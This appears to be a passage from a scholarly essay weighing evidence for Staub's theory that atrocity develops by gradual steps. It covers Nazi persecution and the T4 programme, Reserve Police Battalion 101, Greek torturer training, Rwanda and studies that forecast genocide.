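People's standards can shift. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues had participants judge whether proposals for scientific studies were ethical. As unethical proposals became rarer, participants began to object to harmless ones. Similar shifts occurred when people looked for blue dots or threatening faces, and warning people or paying them to resist did not prevent the change. People apparently judge a case partly by comparing it with others they have seen recently.

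In that experiment, standards became stricter because wrongdoing became rarer. An atrocity would require the opposite, that people tolerate mild abuse more as worse abuse becomes common. Ethics Unwrapped, a site about behavioural ethics, quotes a soldier who served at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused inmates. At first she was shocked to see a naked prisoner with underwear on his head. The next day she saw something worse, and the first scene no longer seemed so bad.

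Her account is only an anecdote, but it suggests that people's standards may shift only after the abuse has worsened. She had come to tolerate the previous day's abuse, but the new abuse still struck her as worse. If comparison were the only process involved, each new step would still shock people, although they might no longer object to the earlier ones. Levari's result also suggests that standards could recover once abuse became rare again.

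### When each route leads further

The experiments by Welsh and by Köbis may conflict because their first steps were so different. Many people would hardly call it cheating to overstate a test score for 25 cents. Inviting an official to a banquet to win a contract is plainly a bribe, so anyone unwilling to bribe would refuse. A gradual approach probably leads further when the first step doesn't look like wrongdoing and people can continue without making a new decision each time. If even the smallest step is obviously wrong, or a single act offers a large gain, a sudden offer probably leads further. The experiments also differ in many other ways, so researchers would need to test this hypothesis by varying the first step within one experiment.

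Persecution may draw people in through small steps or through one large one. An official who adds a column for religion to a form does nothing that looks harmful, and may later find it normal to use the column to dismiss people. But a man who gets the chance to seize his neighbour's house during a massacre may take it without any smaller steps beforehand. Staub's theory of gradual escalation fits the official much better than it fits the man who seizes the house.

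## Do states reach genocide by steps?

In April 1933, Germany's new Nazi government made civil servants fill in questionnaires about their grandparents and began to dismiss those who had a Jewish one. Nine years later, the same government was gassing Jews in camps that existed only for that purpose. Staub based much of his theory on this sequence, but the sequence alone doesn't show that each step helped cause the next.

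### Germany from 1933 to 1942

On 1 April 1933, two months after Hitler became chancellor, stormtroopers stood outside Jewish shops and the offices of Jewish doctors and lawyers to turn people away. The boycott lasted a day, and many Germans ignored it. The civil service law passed six days later mattered more because it made sorting people by descent a routine part of administration. Many of the personnel officers and university rectors who did the sorting had held their posts before the Nazis came to power.

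A law of July 1933 brought similar work into medicine and had doctors acting for the state against people in their care. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mentally and Physically Handicapped* explains that the law forced the sterilisation of people with conditions considered hereditary, including schizophrenia, epilepsy, blindness and deafness. New "hereditary health courts", each with a judge and two doctors, ordered the operations.

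The Nuremberg Laws of September 1935 took citizenship from Jews and banned marriage and sex between Jews and other Germans. In November, a decree defined anyone with at least three Jewish grandparents as Jewish, along with some people who had two. Later measures could rely on this definition. Registrars refused to marry mixed couples, neighbours reported love affairs to the police, and judges tried the people involved, so careful people avoided even ordinary contact with Jews.

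In the pogrom of November 1938, party members and stormtroopers burned hundreds of synagogues, wrecked thousands of shops and killed at least 91 people. The police sent about 30,000 Jewish men to concentration camps. Some Germans joined in the looting, and others disliked the disorder. The government then fined the Jews a billion marks and closed their remaining businesses. In January 1939, it put Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the Security Police, in charge of a central office for Jewish emigration. Open violence in the streets was now possible, and the SS controlled policy toward the Jews, but the new office was still meant to make them leave.

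The Nazi state's first programme of mass murder targeted disabled people. In August 1939, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi "Euthanasia" Program*, the Interior Ministry ordered doctors, nurses and midwives to report children under three with severe disabilities. Medical staff in special wards killed these children with drugs or starved them. They later killed patients as old as seventeen, and at least 10,000 children died. In autumn 1939, Hitler signed a secret authorisation that protected those involved from prosecution, and his private chancellery set up an office to kill disabled adults. The staff called the operation T4, after the office's address in Berlin. Teams of three doctors chose the victims from questionnaires that looked like a statistical survey. By August 1941, when Hitler ordered a halt after public protests, T4 staff had gassed 70,273 people at six sites.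 Medical staff kept killing children, and a year later they resumed killing adults, now with drugs and starvation.

German troops had meanwhile conquered Poland, bringing close to two million more Jews under German rule. The occupiers forced them into ghettos, where many died of hunger and disease. After the invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941, mobile SS and police units called Einsatzgruppen began shooting Jews, with help from police battalions, the army and local auxiliaries. Most of their first victims were men, but by late summer they were killing entire communities. In two days at the end of September, they shot more than 33,000 people at Babi Yar, a ravine in Kyiv.

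The SS began gassing Jews in vans at Chelmno in December 1941. In January 1942, Heydrich met senior officials from the main ministries at Wannsee in Berlin to coordinate the murder of Jews throughout Europe. The camps at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka opened between March and July. By then the killing required diplomats, railway managers and local police in many countries, and for its organisers it was official policy.

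The order of events fits Staub's theory, but the pace was very uneven. Germany spent more than eight years excluding and robbing Jews before it began to murder them systematically, then went from shooting men to shooting whole communities in a few weeks. War may have mattered more than accumulated habit, since it put millions of Jews under German control, closed most emigration routes and made killing easier to hide. Staub would reply that a country without those eight years of persecution would have acted differently given the same opportunity.

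The killing of disabled people also complicates the idea of a single line of steps. In 1940, the state was dispossessing German Jews but gassing patients, most of whom were not Jewish. If the sequence is a continuum, harming one group must have made it easier to harm another. By autumn 1941, SS and police units had murdered some 30,000 patients in Pomerania, West Prussia and occupied Poland to make room for ethnic German settlers. The museum attributes these killings mainly to economic aims, which makes them similar to the seizures of land that Staub found hard to fit into his theory.

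### How T4 staff came to run the death camps

The clearest link between two of these steps is the men who took part in both. The historian Sara Berger traced them in a chapter of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's *Mass Murder of People with Disabilities and the Holocaust* (2019). At least 117 men moved from T4 to occupied Poland, and 112 of them worked at Belzec, Sobibor or Treblinka. With the help of guards trained at Trawniki, they killed about 1.6 million Jews in a year and a half. All the commandants of the three camps came from T4. The men stayed on T4's payroll, and many of their families took holidays at its house on an Austrian lake.

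Twenty-seven of these men had been craftsmen at T4, about 20 had burned corpses there, and slightly more had been nurses or had accompanied patients on the buses. Others had been drivers, clerks, guards or farmers. Only one, Irmfried Eberl, was a doctor, and he became the first commandant of Treblinka.

The T4 men took their methods to the new camps. At the T4 sites, buses had stopped in garages on the premises so that patients had only a short way to walk, and at the camps, railway ramps likewise brought victims close to the gas chambers. The men again used undressing rooms and false shower heads to deceive people, but they replaced bottled carbon monoxide with engine exhaust. They decided against building crematoria because they knew from T4 how long bodies take to burn.

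The earlier killings clearly made the later ones easier to carry out, but it's less clear that they changed the men who took part. Alfred Spiess, who prosecuted Treblinka staff after the war, thought they did. Paola, in *The Forgotten History of Disabled Children Under Nazism*, quotes him as saying that the defendants "became accustomed to killing" in the euthanasia project. Erich Bauer, who ran the gas chambers at Sobibor, similarly said that murder was already his comrades' profession.

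But Berger's comparison of the men is evidence against the idea that killing hardens people. She did not find that those who had been closest to the killing at T4 behaved worse in the camps than those who had been further from it. Bauer, for example, had been a driver in Berlin. August Miete and Willy Mentz had worked on farms attached to T4 sites, and at Treblinka they systematically shot prisoners and new arrivals.

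This is some of the best historical evidence against learning by doing, but both groups in the comparison had worked for a murder programme. The driver and the farmers may have grown used to the idea of murder without seeing many bodies. Their superiors had also chosen whom to send. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum notes that many of the Germans on the camps' staff were T4 personnel who had shown themselves reliable. Reliable men might have behaved the same way without any experience of killing.

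The men from T4 committed new kinds of cruelty in the camps in Poland. At T4, they had kept up the pretence of a merciful death. In the camps, they drove people to the gas chambers with whips and rifle butts, and some tortured prisoners and infants for no practical purpose. Staub would expect this kind of escalation. But Berger points out that the camps lacked a bureaucracy like T4's above them, so men who had always been capable of such cruelty may just have had more freedom.

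### A plan or a process?

Historians have long disagreed about whether the Nazis planned this sequence. Intentionalists, such as Lucy Dawidowicz, argued that Hitler meant to destroy the Jews long before he could, and that the earlier measures were stages toward that goal. They cited his early writings and a January 1939 speech in which he predicted the annihilation of the Jews in Europe if another world war broke out.

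In a 1976 essay, Hans Mommsen described a process he called "cumulative radicalization", in which a regime reaches mass murder through a series of crises and improvised responses, without anyone having planned the outcome. Nazi agencies competed for power and for the approval of Hitler, who often left them to work out what he wanted. Each measure also created problems that prompted a harsher one. Officials took away Jews' livelihoods and then complained that Jews were a burden. After packing them into ghettos, they complained of hunger and typhus.

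Policy before 1941 fits Mommsen's account better. The regime pressed Jews to emigrate until 1941, and in 1940 officials seriously considered shipping them to Madagascar. If the regime had already decided to kill all the Jews, it is unlikely that it would have helped so many leave.

The origins of Belzec also fit this pattern. In September 1941, Odilo Globocnik, the SS and police leader in Lublin, asked Himmler for permission to kill part of the Jewish population of his district. At about the same time, he met the heads of T4, whose experienced staff had little to do. Himmler agreed in mid-October, and construction soon began. According to Berger's chapter for IHRA, it was unclear for the first few months how large the project would become or how many T4 men it would need. One of the largest killing operations in history seems to have started as a regional project.

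But Globocnik still needed Himmler's permission, and agencies that only competed with each other could not have organised deportations from an entire continent. JewishGen, a genealogy organisation, notes that no direct evidence of an order for the Final Solution, written or unwritten, has surfaced. This doesn't tell us much, because Hitler could have given one in private. Pine, in *Genocide ... twentieth-century warnings for the twenty-first century*, holds that genocide is always planned from above. This could be true even if Mommsen is right about the 1930s, since leaders can make a plan late. Most historians now take a middle position, in which Hitler's hatred set the direction and the decision to kill all the Jews emerged in 1941.

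If the intentionalists are right, Hitler's aims did not change along the way, so Staub was wrong about him but could still be right about everyone else. A registrar who refused to marry a Jew and a non-Jew in 1935 did not know what would happen in 1942, and refusing may have changed his view of Jews whether or not Hitler had a plan. A leader who knew his followers would refuse to kill might even choose small steps because he expected the steps to change them.

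Mommsen's view seems to fit Staub's better, but it explains escalation differently. An ambitious official might propose harsher measures every year because doing so wins promotion, without caring any less about Jews than he did at the start. Each step would then make the next more likely without changing anyone's values. To support Staub, historians would need evidence that officials' beliefs changed as well as their proposals, and settling the dispute about planning would not provide it.

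### Earlier massacres of Armenians and Tutsis

In 1894–96, under Sultan Abdul Hamid II, soldiers, Kurdish irregulars and mobs killed at least 100,000 Armenians in the Ottoman Empire. The massacres followed Armenian demands for reform and stopped before destroying the community. In 1915, the authorities arrested Armenian leaders in Constantinople, killed most of the men, and marched women and children toward the Syrian desert, where hundreds of thousands died.

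A different government carried out the genocide, so the progression is less clear than it first appears. The Young Turks had opposed Abdul Hamid, and they forced him to restore the constitution in 1908 with the support of Armenian parties. Massacres around Adana killed about 20,000 Armenians in 1909, yet the largest Armenian party went on cooperating with the new rulers. Relations collapsed after the empire lost most of its European territory in the Balkan Wars of 1912–13. The empire then entered the First World War and suffered a disastrous defeat by Russia in the winter of 1914–15. Donald Bloxham applied Mommsen's idea to this case in 2003, arguing that the policy of destruction developed during the war.

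The earlier massacres may still have mattered. Officials learned from them that they could kill Armenians without serious punishment from foreign powers, and many Muslims gained property they might have had to return. Both were reasons to kill again, but they depended more on lessons and interests than on a change in the killers themselves.

In Rwanda, the gap was even longer, at about thirty years. *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (Harff, 2003) lists a campaign against Tutsis in 1963–64 that killed 12,000 to 20,000 people, and the genocide of 1994, which killed 500,000 to a million. But smaller massacres took place shortly before the genocide. After Tutsi exiles invaded from Uganda in October 1990, local officials and militias killed about 2,000 Tutsis in a series of attacks over three years, and the state punished almost nobody.

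These attacks fit Staub's theory better than the earlier massacres of Armenians do, because some of the same officials were still in office in 1994. But the attacks took place during a civil war against a mainly Tutsi army, and the war could have caused both the small massacres and the genocide.

### Does earlier mass killing predict later killing?

Barbara Harff studied 126 episodes between 1955 and 1997 in which a state suffered a civil war or its regime collapsed. Genocide or politicide (her term for the mass murder of political groups) began in 35 of them. She looked for conditions that distinguished these 35 from the other 91.

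Harff's model used six conditions to distinguish political crises that led to genocide or politicide from those that didn't, with about 74% accuracy. The conditions were severe political upheaval, an earlier genocide or politicide in the same country, an ideology that justifies persecuting some group, autocracy, rule by an ethnic minority and low foreign trade. An earlier genocide or politicide multiplied the odds of another by 3.39, which would raise a 10% risk to about 27%. The evidence for this effect was weak, because chance would produce one this large about one time in eleven even if earlier killings made no difference. Harff explained the effect by habituation, meaning that leaders and security forces get used to mass killing as a way of dealing with opponents, which is close to Staub's view.

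Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, found that Harff had measured conditions in the year before the killing for episodes that led to genocide, but around the start of the crisis for the others. Hazlett took all the measurements from the year before the crisis began, as a forecaster would have to do. The odds of genocide were then about 1.8 times as high in states with an earlier genocide, a smaller difference than Harff had found and one that could easily be due to chance. Dropping earlier genocide and minority rule as predictors made the forecasts no less accurate at the threshold Harff had used.

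Hazlett's alternative model treats genocide as a strategy that certain regimes use against serious threats. Its predictors include whether the crisis began with a war and how strong the state is. This model fitted the data considerably better, and adding earlier genocide as a predictor did not improve it. On this evidence, what a government believes and fears in a crisis predicts genocide better than whether the country has committed one before.

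But the corrected analysis isn't a fair test of Staub's theory. The records begin in 1955, so a country can count as having no earlier genocide just because it has had no crisis since then in which to commit one. Hazlett also counted each crisis once, even if it included two genocides, which removed cases where one might have led to the other. Most importantly, Harff's definition leaves out brief or isolated massacres, so the killings of Tutsis between 1990 and 1993 don't count as an earlier genocide, even though they are the sort of step Staub had in mind.

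Harff tested one condition that resembles his early steps, active discrimination against a minority. The odds of genocide were roughly twice as high where it was present, but the difference could be due to chance. Discrimination may have its effect earlier, by provoking the rebellions that put a country on her list.

Newer forecasts do rely on past killing. *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024), from the Early Warning Project of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, ranks 168 countries by their risk of a new mass killing. It defines a mass killing as armed groups deliberately killing at least 1,000 civilians from a particular group within a year. The project's model selects useful predictors from more than thirty candidates. The report explains the scores of eight high-risk countries, and a history of mass killing was among the main reasons for all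 eight. Burkina Faso rose from 29th place to sixth, partly because the project had newly recorded a mass killing that began there in 2019.

A "new" mass killing in this model must involve a different perpetrator or a different group of victims, so the forecasts are not just of existing violence continuing. This is relevant to the link between T4 and the death camps, where a state that had killed one group went on to kill another. In tests on later years, about two thirds of the countries that later had a new mass killing had been ranked in the top thirty. But the rankings can be unstable. South Sudan jumped from 86th to 18th although its data had hardly changed.

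The project and Hazlett may both be right. Hazlett compared only countries already in crisis, while the project compares almost all countries. Past killing could help predict which countries will have violent crises without predicting which of those crises will become genocidal.

The project also warns that its predictors are not necessarily causes. A large population predicts mass killing, for example, but does not cause it. A weak government that faces rebels every decade may massacre civilians for the same reason each time. It would then have a history of mass killing even if no massacre had made the next one easier.

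### Persecution that went no further

Suppose that fifty states persecute a minority, and two of them go on to commit genocide. A historian who studies only those two will find persecution before genocide every time, even though the other 48 states did not commit genocide. Staub's four cases have this selection problem because all of them ended in mass killing. The early steps they share may be just as common in countries where nothing worse followed.

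Many countries have committed terrible wrongs that did not end in an attempt to exterminate the victims. The United States and Sweden each sterilised about 60,000 people in the twentieth century, many of them by compulsion, but neither went on to gas its patients as Nazi Germany did. Many American states banned marriage between black and white people for generations, and white mobs lynched thousands of black Americans. South Africa classified its entire population by race and forced millions of people from their homes.

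Even the countries that forecasters consider most at risk usually avoid a new mass killing in any given year. About 1.4% of countries, or roughly two, have a new one each year. India ranked fourth in the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* (2025). The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reported that this was the highest rank of any country without a mass killing already under way, and that India's estimated risk of one by the end of 2026 was 7.5%.

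None of this refutes Staub, who never claimed that the first step makes the last one inevitable. Persecution could greatly increase the risk of genocide and still seldom lead to it, much as most smokers never get lung cancer. But to show that it does increase the risk, researchers would have to follow many states from their first discriminatory laws and compare them with similar states that passed none. Harff's study improves on a set of four genocides because it includes 91 crises that did not become genocidal, but it starts with countries already in crisis, so it leaves out those that persecuted a minority for decades without a war or a coup.

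Researchers also know little about cases where killing began and then stopped. The Social Science Research Council essay *Genocide and the canon of historical tragedy* says that scholars have largely neglected how genocides end, and raises the question of how mass killing stops before it becomes genocide. Without those cases, historians can show that Germany took many steps before the death camps, but they can't say how likely a country that had gone as far as Germany had by 1938 was to go on to genocide.

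## Do individual killers change by steps?

A government can move toward genocide over many years and still assign the killing to people who have never hurt anyone. To find out whether the killers changed by steps, we have to look at what each of them did, in order. The men who tortured prisoners for the Greek military dictatorship of 1967–74 come closest to Staub's account.

### How the Greek army trained torturers

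*The Education of a Torturer* (Gibson and Haritos-Fatouros, 1986) reconstructs these men's training from the testimony of 21 former military policemen at trials in Athens in 1975. Mika Haritos-Fatouros, a Greek psychologist, also interviewed 16 of them afterwards. All were conscripts, and she found no record of delinquent or disturbed behaviour before their service.

The army first picked recruits who were physically strong and came from anticommunist families, so they already disliked the likely victims. The military police then looked for men who were aggressive and intelligent, could keep their mouths shut, and would report on their comrades.

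Basic training began with abuse. Officers punched, kicked and flogged the recruits, made them run until they collapsed, and had them promise on their knees to obey the commander-in-chief. They also told the recruits how lucky they were to belong to a force whose members could "even flog a major". The recruits heard daily lectures against communism, and trainers called the prisoners "worms". The men developed a slang in which a "tea party" was a group beating with fists, and a "tea party with toast" was one with clubs.

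Some of the recruits then joined the Persecution Section, which tortured political prisoners. New men first carried food to the cells, then stood guard while veterans tortured a prisoner. Occasionally a veteran told them to give the prisoner "some blows". After that they had to join in group beatings, and later to use other methods of torture. Only the last step was abrupt. The commander-in-chief announced without warning that a man was now a warder or chief torturer, which left the man no time to think about it.

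Somebody designed this continuum, and the officers apparently believed that the order of the steps mattered. They may have been right, but the army did not test this by sending a comparison group straight to the last step. Men chosen for their politics and then beaten into obedience might have tortured prisoners without first carrying food to them.

It is also hard to tell whether the men's values changed. Torturers got extra leave, free restaurant meals and the use of police cars, and they lived under constant threat. One officer used to say that any warder who helped a prisoner would take the prisoner's place, and the whole platoon would flog him. Michaelis Petrou, a former torturer, said that you beat people when the officers told you to and stopped when they told you to. That sounds more like obedience than a new view of right and wrong. After the dictatorship fell, former torturers reported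 nightmares, irritability and depression, though those Haritos-Fatouros interviewed were leading normal lives. If Staub is right, some of the change in them should have outlasted the pressure. Their distress lasted, but there is little sign that they still thought torture was acceptable.

Gibson and Haritos-Fatouros found similar methods in the training of US Marines and Green Berets. Haritos-Fatouros told a newspaper that elite units everywhere train in much the same way, but that only some states use such soldiers for atrocities (Daly, *The ordinary people who are capable of evil*). If so, the training may make men able to torture, but whether they do depends largely on what their superiors want.

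### The first massacre of Reserve Police Battalion 101

The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 killed on a far larger scale with almost no preparation. The historian Christopher Browning studied the battalion using the postwar interrogations of 210 former members. According to his *One Day in Jozefow* (1991), the battalion had about 500 men, most of them from Hamburg, with an average age of 39. Many were dockers and lorry drivers. About a quarter of the rank and file belonged to the Nazi Party, but all of them had grown up before it came to power, in a city where it was relatively weak.

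The battalion left for Poland in June 1942. At dawn on 13 July, its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, gathered the men outside the village of Józefów. With tears in his eyes, he told them to round up the village's 1,800 Jews, send the young men to a labour camp, and shoot the rest, about 1,500 women, children and old people. He said he didn't like the orders either, and that it might help to remember the bombs falling on women and children in Germany. Then he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. One man stepped forward. When his captain began to berate him, Trapp told the captain to hold his tongue. Ten or twelve others then stepped forward too.

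The policemen marched their victims into the forest, made them lie face down, and shot them at point-blank range. More men dropped out as the day went on. Some asked a sergeant for other duties, some stayed near the trucks and tried to look busy, and some missed on purpose. One man shot an old woman and could not continue. Another fired past his fourth victim, ran into the woods and vomited. But most kept shooting until dusk. That evening they ate almost nothing and drank heavily, and that night one of them woke from a nightmare firing his gun into the ceiling.

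The claim that killers would at first have refused is usually impossible to check. Trapp came close to checking it when he offered to excuse men from the shooting, and only about a dozen accepted. The rest did not need a series of smaller cruelties before they would shoot unarmed people. But it was a poor test, because they had only moments to decide, in front of all their comrades, and younger men may have thought the offer did not apply to them.

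The previous autumn, some of these policemen had already guarded the building where the authorities assembled Hamburg's Jews for deportation, and a few had guarded the trains. It would help to know whether these men were more willing to shoot than the others.

In a chapter reprinted from his 1992 book *Ordinary Men*, Browning (2024) gave most weight to conformity. The battalion had to kill the Jews of Józefów, but no individual had to, so anyone who stepped out left a horrible job to his comrades and seemed to be criticising them. For the majority, Browning wrote, "It was easier for them to shoot." To avoid seeming critical, most of those who refused said that they were too weak to kill, rather than that killing was wrong.

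### What happened to the men afterwards

The policemen who had shot all day at Józefów found later operations much easier, and Browning concluded that brutalisation was an effect of the killing and not its cause. Some who had been horrified at Józefów later volunteered for firing squads and for "Jew hunts", patrols that searched the countryside for Jews in hiding and shot them. Lieutenant Gnade, who had once hurried his men back from Minsk so that they would not be involved in killing, later learned to enjoy it.

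Gnade and the volunteers are good evidence for learning by doing, because the same men changed. The battalion's general ease is weaker evidence, because its work changed too. After Józefów, it carried out more shootings, but more often it drove Jews out of ghettos and onto trains to the extermination camp at Treblinka. Auxiliaries trained at Trawniki did much of the worst violence, and the policemen later insisted that they had only been in the cordon. A man who finds it easier to stand in a cordon than to shoot a child has not necessarily become crueller. Each new task may also have seemed mild to him compared with Józefów.

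Browning estimated that perhaps 10% of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20%, did not become killers. Under unwritten rules, officers asked for volunteers for small shootings or took men they knew to be willing, and for large ones they did not force anyone who refused to kill. Some refusers got extra guard duty and no promotion. Lieutenant Buchmann, who owned a timber business, had refused to take part the evening before the massacre and openly disapproved of it. Trapp kept him out of later actions against Jews, and in November 1942 his superiors recalled him to Hamburg, where he did get a promotion. He still led his men to a killing once, when the local Security Police ordered it and Trapp was not there to protect him.

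Except for open critics like Buchmann, the refusers still had to help with cordons and roundups. If taking part in small ways reliably led to worse, these duties should have drawn them into the shooting. Officers sometimes pressed a known refuser into it, but most of those who wanted to stay out seem to have succeeded. Refusing also seems to have been learned by doing. An early refusal apparently made the next one easier, because everyone then knew the man's position and nobody expected him to shoot.

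### Were the policemen willing from the start?

Daniel Goldhagen, a political scientist, thought the policemen had very little reluctance to overcome. He and Browning debated this at a symposium published as *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996). Goldhagen argued that most Germans had long believed that Jews were a deadly danger to Germany and had to be removed from it, so when the state asked ordinary men to kill Jews, they thought it was right to do so. If he was right, the men of Battalion 101 did not have to change very much between leaving Hamburg and shooting Jews in the forest.

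Goldhagen pointed to the men's enthusiasm. One member of the battalion testified that there were always enough volunteers for the firing squads, and that at Józefów there were too many. Another said that photographs of the operations hung on a wall and anyone could order copies. Goldhagen also described killings that neither obedience nor fear of punishment can explain, on a march of prisoners from the camp at Helmbrechts in the last weeks of the war. One of Himmler's adjutants ordered the guards to stop killing Jews and treat them well. Over the next three weeks the guards killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women on the march, but none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women who had set out with them.

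Browning agreed that many Germans had killed willingly, but he denied that one belief could explain them all. His best evidence came from Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew who passed as a Pole and worked for eight months as an interpreter at a German police post in Mir, in Belorussia. Unlike a defendant, Rufeisen had no reason to make the policemen look reluctant. Three of the thirteen never joined the expeditions against Jews, and nobody bothered them about it. One of the others was a sadist, but Rufeisen had the impression that the policemen generally thought killing Jews was dirty and best not discussed.

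Browning also noted that Battalion 101 included fourteen young men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up with German antisemitism. A German witness said they were present at all of their company's actions after Józefów. The comparison would be revealing if the evidence were better, but only one witness described what they did in any detail. Two of the Luxembourgers later published accounts of their service that listed every small act of resistance but never mentioned Jews. Browning inferred from this silence that the Luxembourgers had behaved like everyone else.

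Finally, he described how the battalion's policemen also killed defenceless people who were not Jewish. In January 1943, a group of them were on their way to the cinema when they heard that Poles had shot a German policeman. They went to the village of Niezdów, killed twelve to fifteen elderly Poles, mostly women, and returned to the cinema.

The men's distress at Józefów does not settle the dispute, because someone can approve of a killing and still be sick when he has to do it. But Goldhagen's single explanation does not easily explain the men who refused, or Gnade, who went from avoiding killing to enjoying it. The Helmbrechts march is hard to explain if the victims' identity hardly mattered. Staub's theory can account for both, since he thought that long-standing contempt for Jews prepared Germans to persecute them and that persecuting them increased the contempt. If Goldhagen is right,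 persecuting Jews added little to the contempt that Germans already felt.

### How quickly people joined in Rwanda

Many killers in Rwanda also had little time to change. The 1994 genocide lasted about three months, and *Social networks and close quarters* (McDoom, 2021) calls the speed of the violence unprecedented in human history. Most of the killers were Hutu civilians with simple weapons who often knew their victims.

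The southern prefecture of Butare, where about a quarter of the population was Tutsi, stayed peaceful for two weeks after the assassination of Rwanda's president set off the genocide. Then extremists killed the prefect, who had tried to prevent violence, and brought in killers from elsewhere. Many Hutus who had refused to attack Tutsis now joined in. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of Action at the Micro Level of Genocide* (Luft, 2015) contrasts Butare with the commune of Giti, where local leaders opposed the killing, extremists never took control, rebel forces soon arrived, and most Tutsis survived. The Hutus who joined in at Butare had seen what happened to those who refused, and this probably explains the change better than a hatred of their neighbours formed within two weeks.

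The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 perpetrators from across Rwanda, and nearly 70% of them had a Tutsi relative. Many had joined because an official or a group of men came to their home, or stopped them on the road, and told them to come along. Straus concluded that pressure from other Hutus and fear in the middle of a war did more to bring people in than long-standing hatred. One man told Straus that his brother had been caught taking food to Tutsi refugees, and that the official who caught him had killers attack him. The brother was still alive when the official ordered the man to behead him, and a reservist held a gun to the man's head until he did. The man had not taken part in any violence before, and the threat can explain the killing without any gradual change in him.

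Not everyone was threatened with a gun. Some men paid a fine, often about 2,000 francs, to stay at home, which was easier for the rich. Omar McDoom, another political scientist, studied 3,426 residents of one community and found that participants often lived in the same household or neighbourhood as other participants. Relatives and neighbours may have pressured each other to join, but they may also have shared the same grudges.

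Fear of the mainly Tutsi rebels also mattered. Officials told people that the rebels were about to restore Tutsi rule and that any Tutsi might be helping them. In *The Psychology of Threat in Intergroup Conflict*, McDoom considers this sense of threat alongside rational calculation and opportunity. Someone who believes his neighbours are about to help an army kill him may attack them without first deciding that they are less than human.

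### Contempt as a result of killing

Many scholars think that people have to dehumanise a group before they can take part in genocide against it. Luft argued that in Rwanda dehumanisation was largely a result of the killing. She analysed 31 interviews with local killers that Straus and other researchers had published. Many of the men described their first killings as horrifying. Some had agreed to kill strangers in return for the lives of Tutsi friends or relatives, so they did not see all Tutsis as the same.

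One killer, Jean-Baptiste, had a Tutsi wife. A crowd told him to kill a man if he wanted to save her. He struck the man with a machete, saw the blood, and jumped back. He said that he and the others later stopped needing orders or the threat of fines and "became naturally cruel". Another killer, Ignace, said that Tutsis had become "people to throw away".

Straus thought that Hutus took part only once they had stopped seeing Tutsis as neighbours and begun to see them as enemies. The two accounts may describe different beliefs. A man could join an attack on the first day because he accepted that Tutsis in general were the enemy, yet still recognise the person in front of him as his neighbour. He might stop recognising his victims as neighbours only after several killings.

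McDoom (2020) also held that extreme beliefs come both before and after violence, a view very close to Staub's theory. In *Radicalization as cause and consequence of violence in genocides and mass killings*, he reinterpreted testimony from Rwanda, the Holocaust, Bosnia and Cambodia, and argued that some killers adopt such beliefs to justify what they have done. He thought this would help explain why perpetrators so often inflict suffering that serves no purpose.

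The testimony is better evidence for the order of events than for self-justification as the cause. Men who went out to kill every day were also getting used to blood and spending their time with other killers, and either could have lowered their opinion of Tutsis. Jean-Baptiste's first killing was not a free choice, yet he says he changed. That fits the large replication on cognitive dissonance, in which students changed their attitudes just as much whether or not they had a choice.

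### People who killed and also saved

Luft (2014) recounts a case from Alison Des Forges's history of the genocide. A militiaman who had killed Tutsis earlier that day came across a soldier about to shoot Marthe, a Tutsi girl the militiaman knew. He told the soldier there was no point in killing her, pushed him away, and paid him about $25 to leave.

According to Campbell (2010), rescuing happens alongside killing in all large genocides, and sometimes the same person does both. He argues that people kill those who are socially distant from them and rescue those they have ties to. But friendship was not always enough to prevent a killing. Olivier, a killer in one of the interviews Luft used, showed a Tutsi boy from his neighbourhood a safe way out. He said he could do it because he was alone; in a group, the others would have told him to kill the boy himself.

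Staub knew that killers can be kind to people outside the group they have excluded from moral concern. But Marthe and the boy belonged to the excluded group, so the exclusion cannot have been complete. Killing seems to have changed what these men would do to Tutsis in general, especially in company, but they seem to have kept their sympathy for some Tutsis they knew.

Luft argued that killers became less likely to rescue Tutsis as they killed more. This fits a gradual change, but it could have other causes. As the weeks went by, extremists punished disobedience more harshly, and fewer of the Tutsis a killer might have wanted to save were still alive.

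### Entering near the end

The continuum can describe a country's path to genocide without describing the path of each killer. The Nazi state had been persecuting Jews for nine years by July 1942, and Rwanda had been through more than three years of civil war and local massacres before the genocide. Both societies moved toward genocide gradually, but many of the people who carried it out joined late and suddenly. A Hamburg docker could commit mass murder in his first month in Poland because others had already written the laws, drawn up the plans and given the orders.

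Staub could reply that the docker had been on the continuum all along as a bystander, and nine years of watching Jews lose their rights probably had changed him to some extent. But the battalion's refusers had watched the same things. The Luxembourgers had lived under German rule for only two years, and if the one witness is right, they took part as readily as anyone.

For people who enter late, learning by doing better explains why they continue than why they begin. At Józefów most men began because their comrades did, and in Rwanda many began because someone came to their door to recruit them. The Greek army took recruits through the steps individually, but the organisers of the massacres in Poland and Rwanda needed, and found, large numbers of killers at once.

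### How far can we trust the killers' own accounts?

Almost everything we know about these changes comes from what the killers said later. Prosecutors in Hamburg began to investigate Battalion 101 as a whole only in 1962, twenty years after Józefów. They put fourteen men on trial in 1967, and five received prison terms, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. Former policemen who spoke to investigators therefore had good reason to be careful. Browning reports that most of them denied having had a choice, and when investigators confronted them with Trapp's offer, they said they had not heard it or could not remember. They also said almost nothing about antisemitism, which is hard to interpret because German law treated racial hatred as a motive that could make a killing murder.

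Amnesty International had to rely on unofficial transcripts in newspapers for its 1977 report on the Greek trials, because the official minutes existed only as notes.

A story of gradual change is also convenient for a killer, because it lets him present himself as a decent man ruined by circumstances. Goldhagen therefore left out any testimony that excused the speaker unless other evidence supported it. Browning objected that this method removes most signs of reluctance before the analysis begins, so it was almost certain to find willing killers. He preferred to judge each statement by its detail and by what other witnesses said. The man who had vomited in the forest, for example, at first told investigators that he remembered only a few minor deportations. Two days later he came back uninvited, described the shootings, and said he wanted to unburden his conscience. He had little to gain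 by returning, which makes him more believable than most, but Browning's method depends heavily on the historian's judgment.

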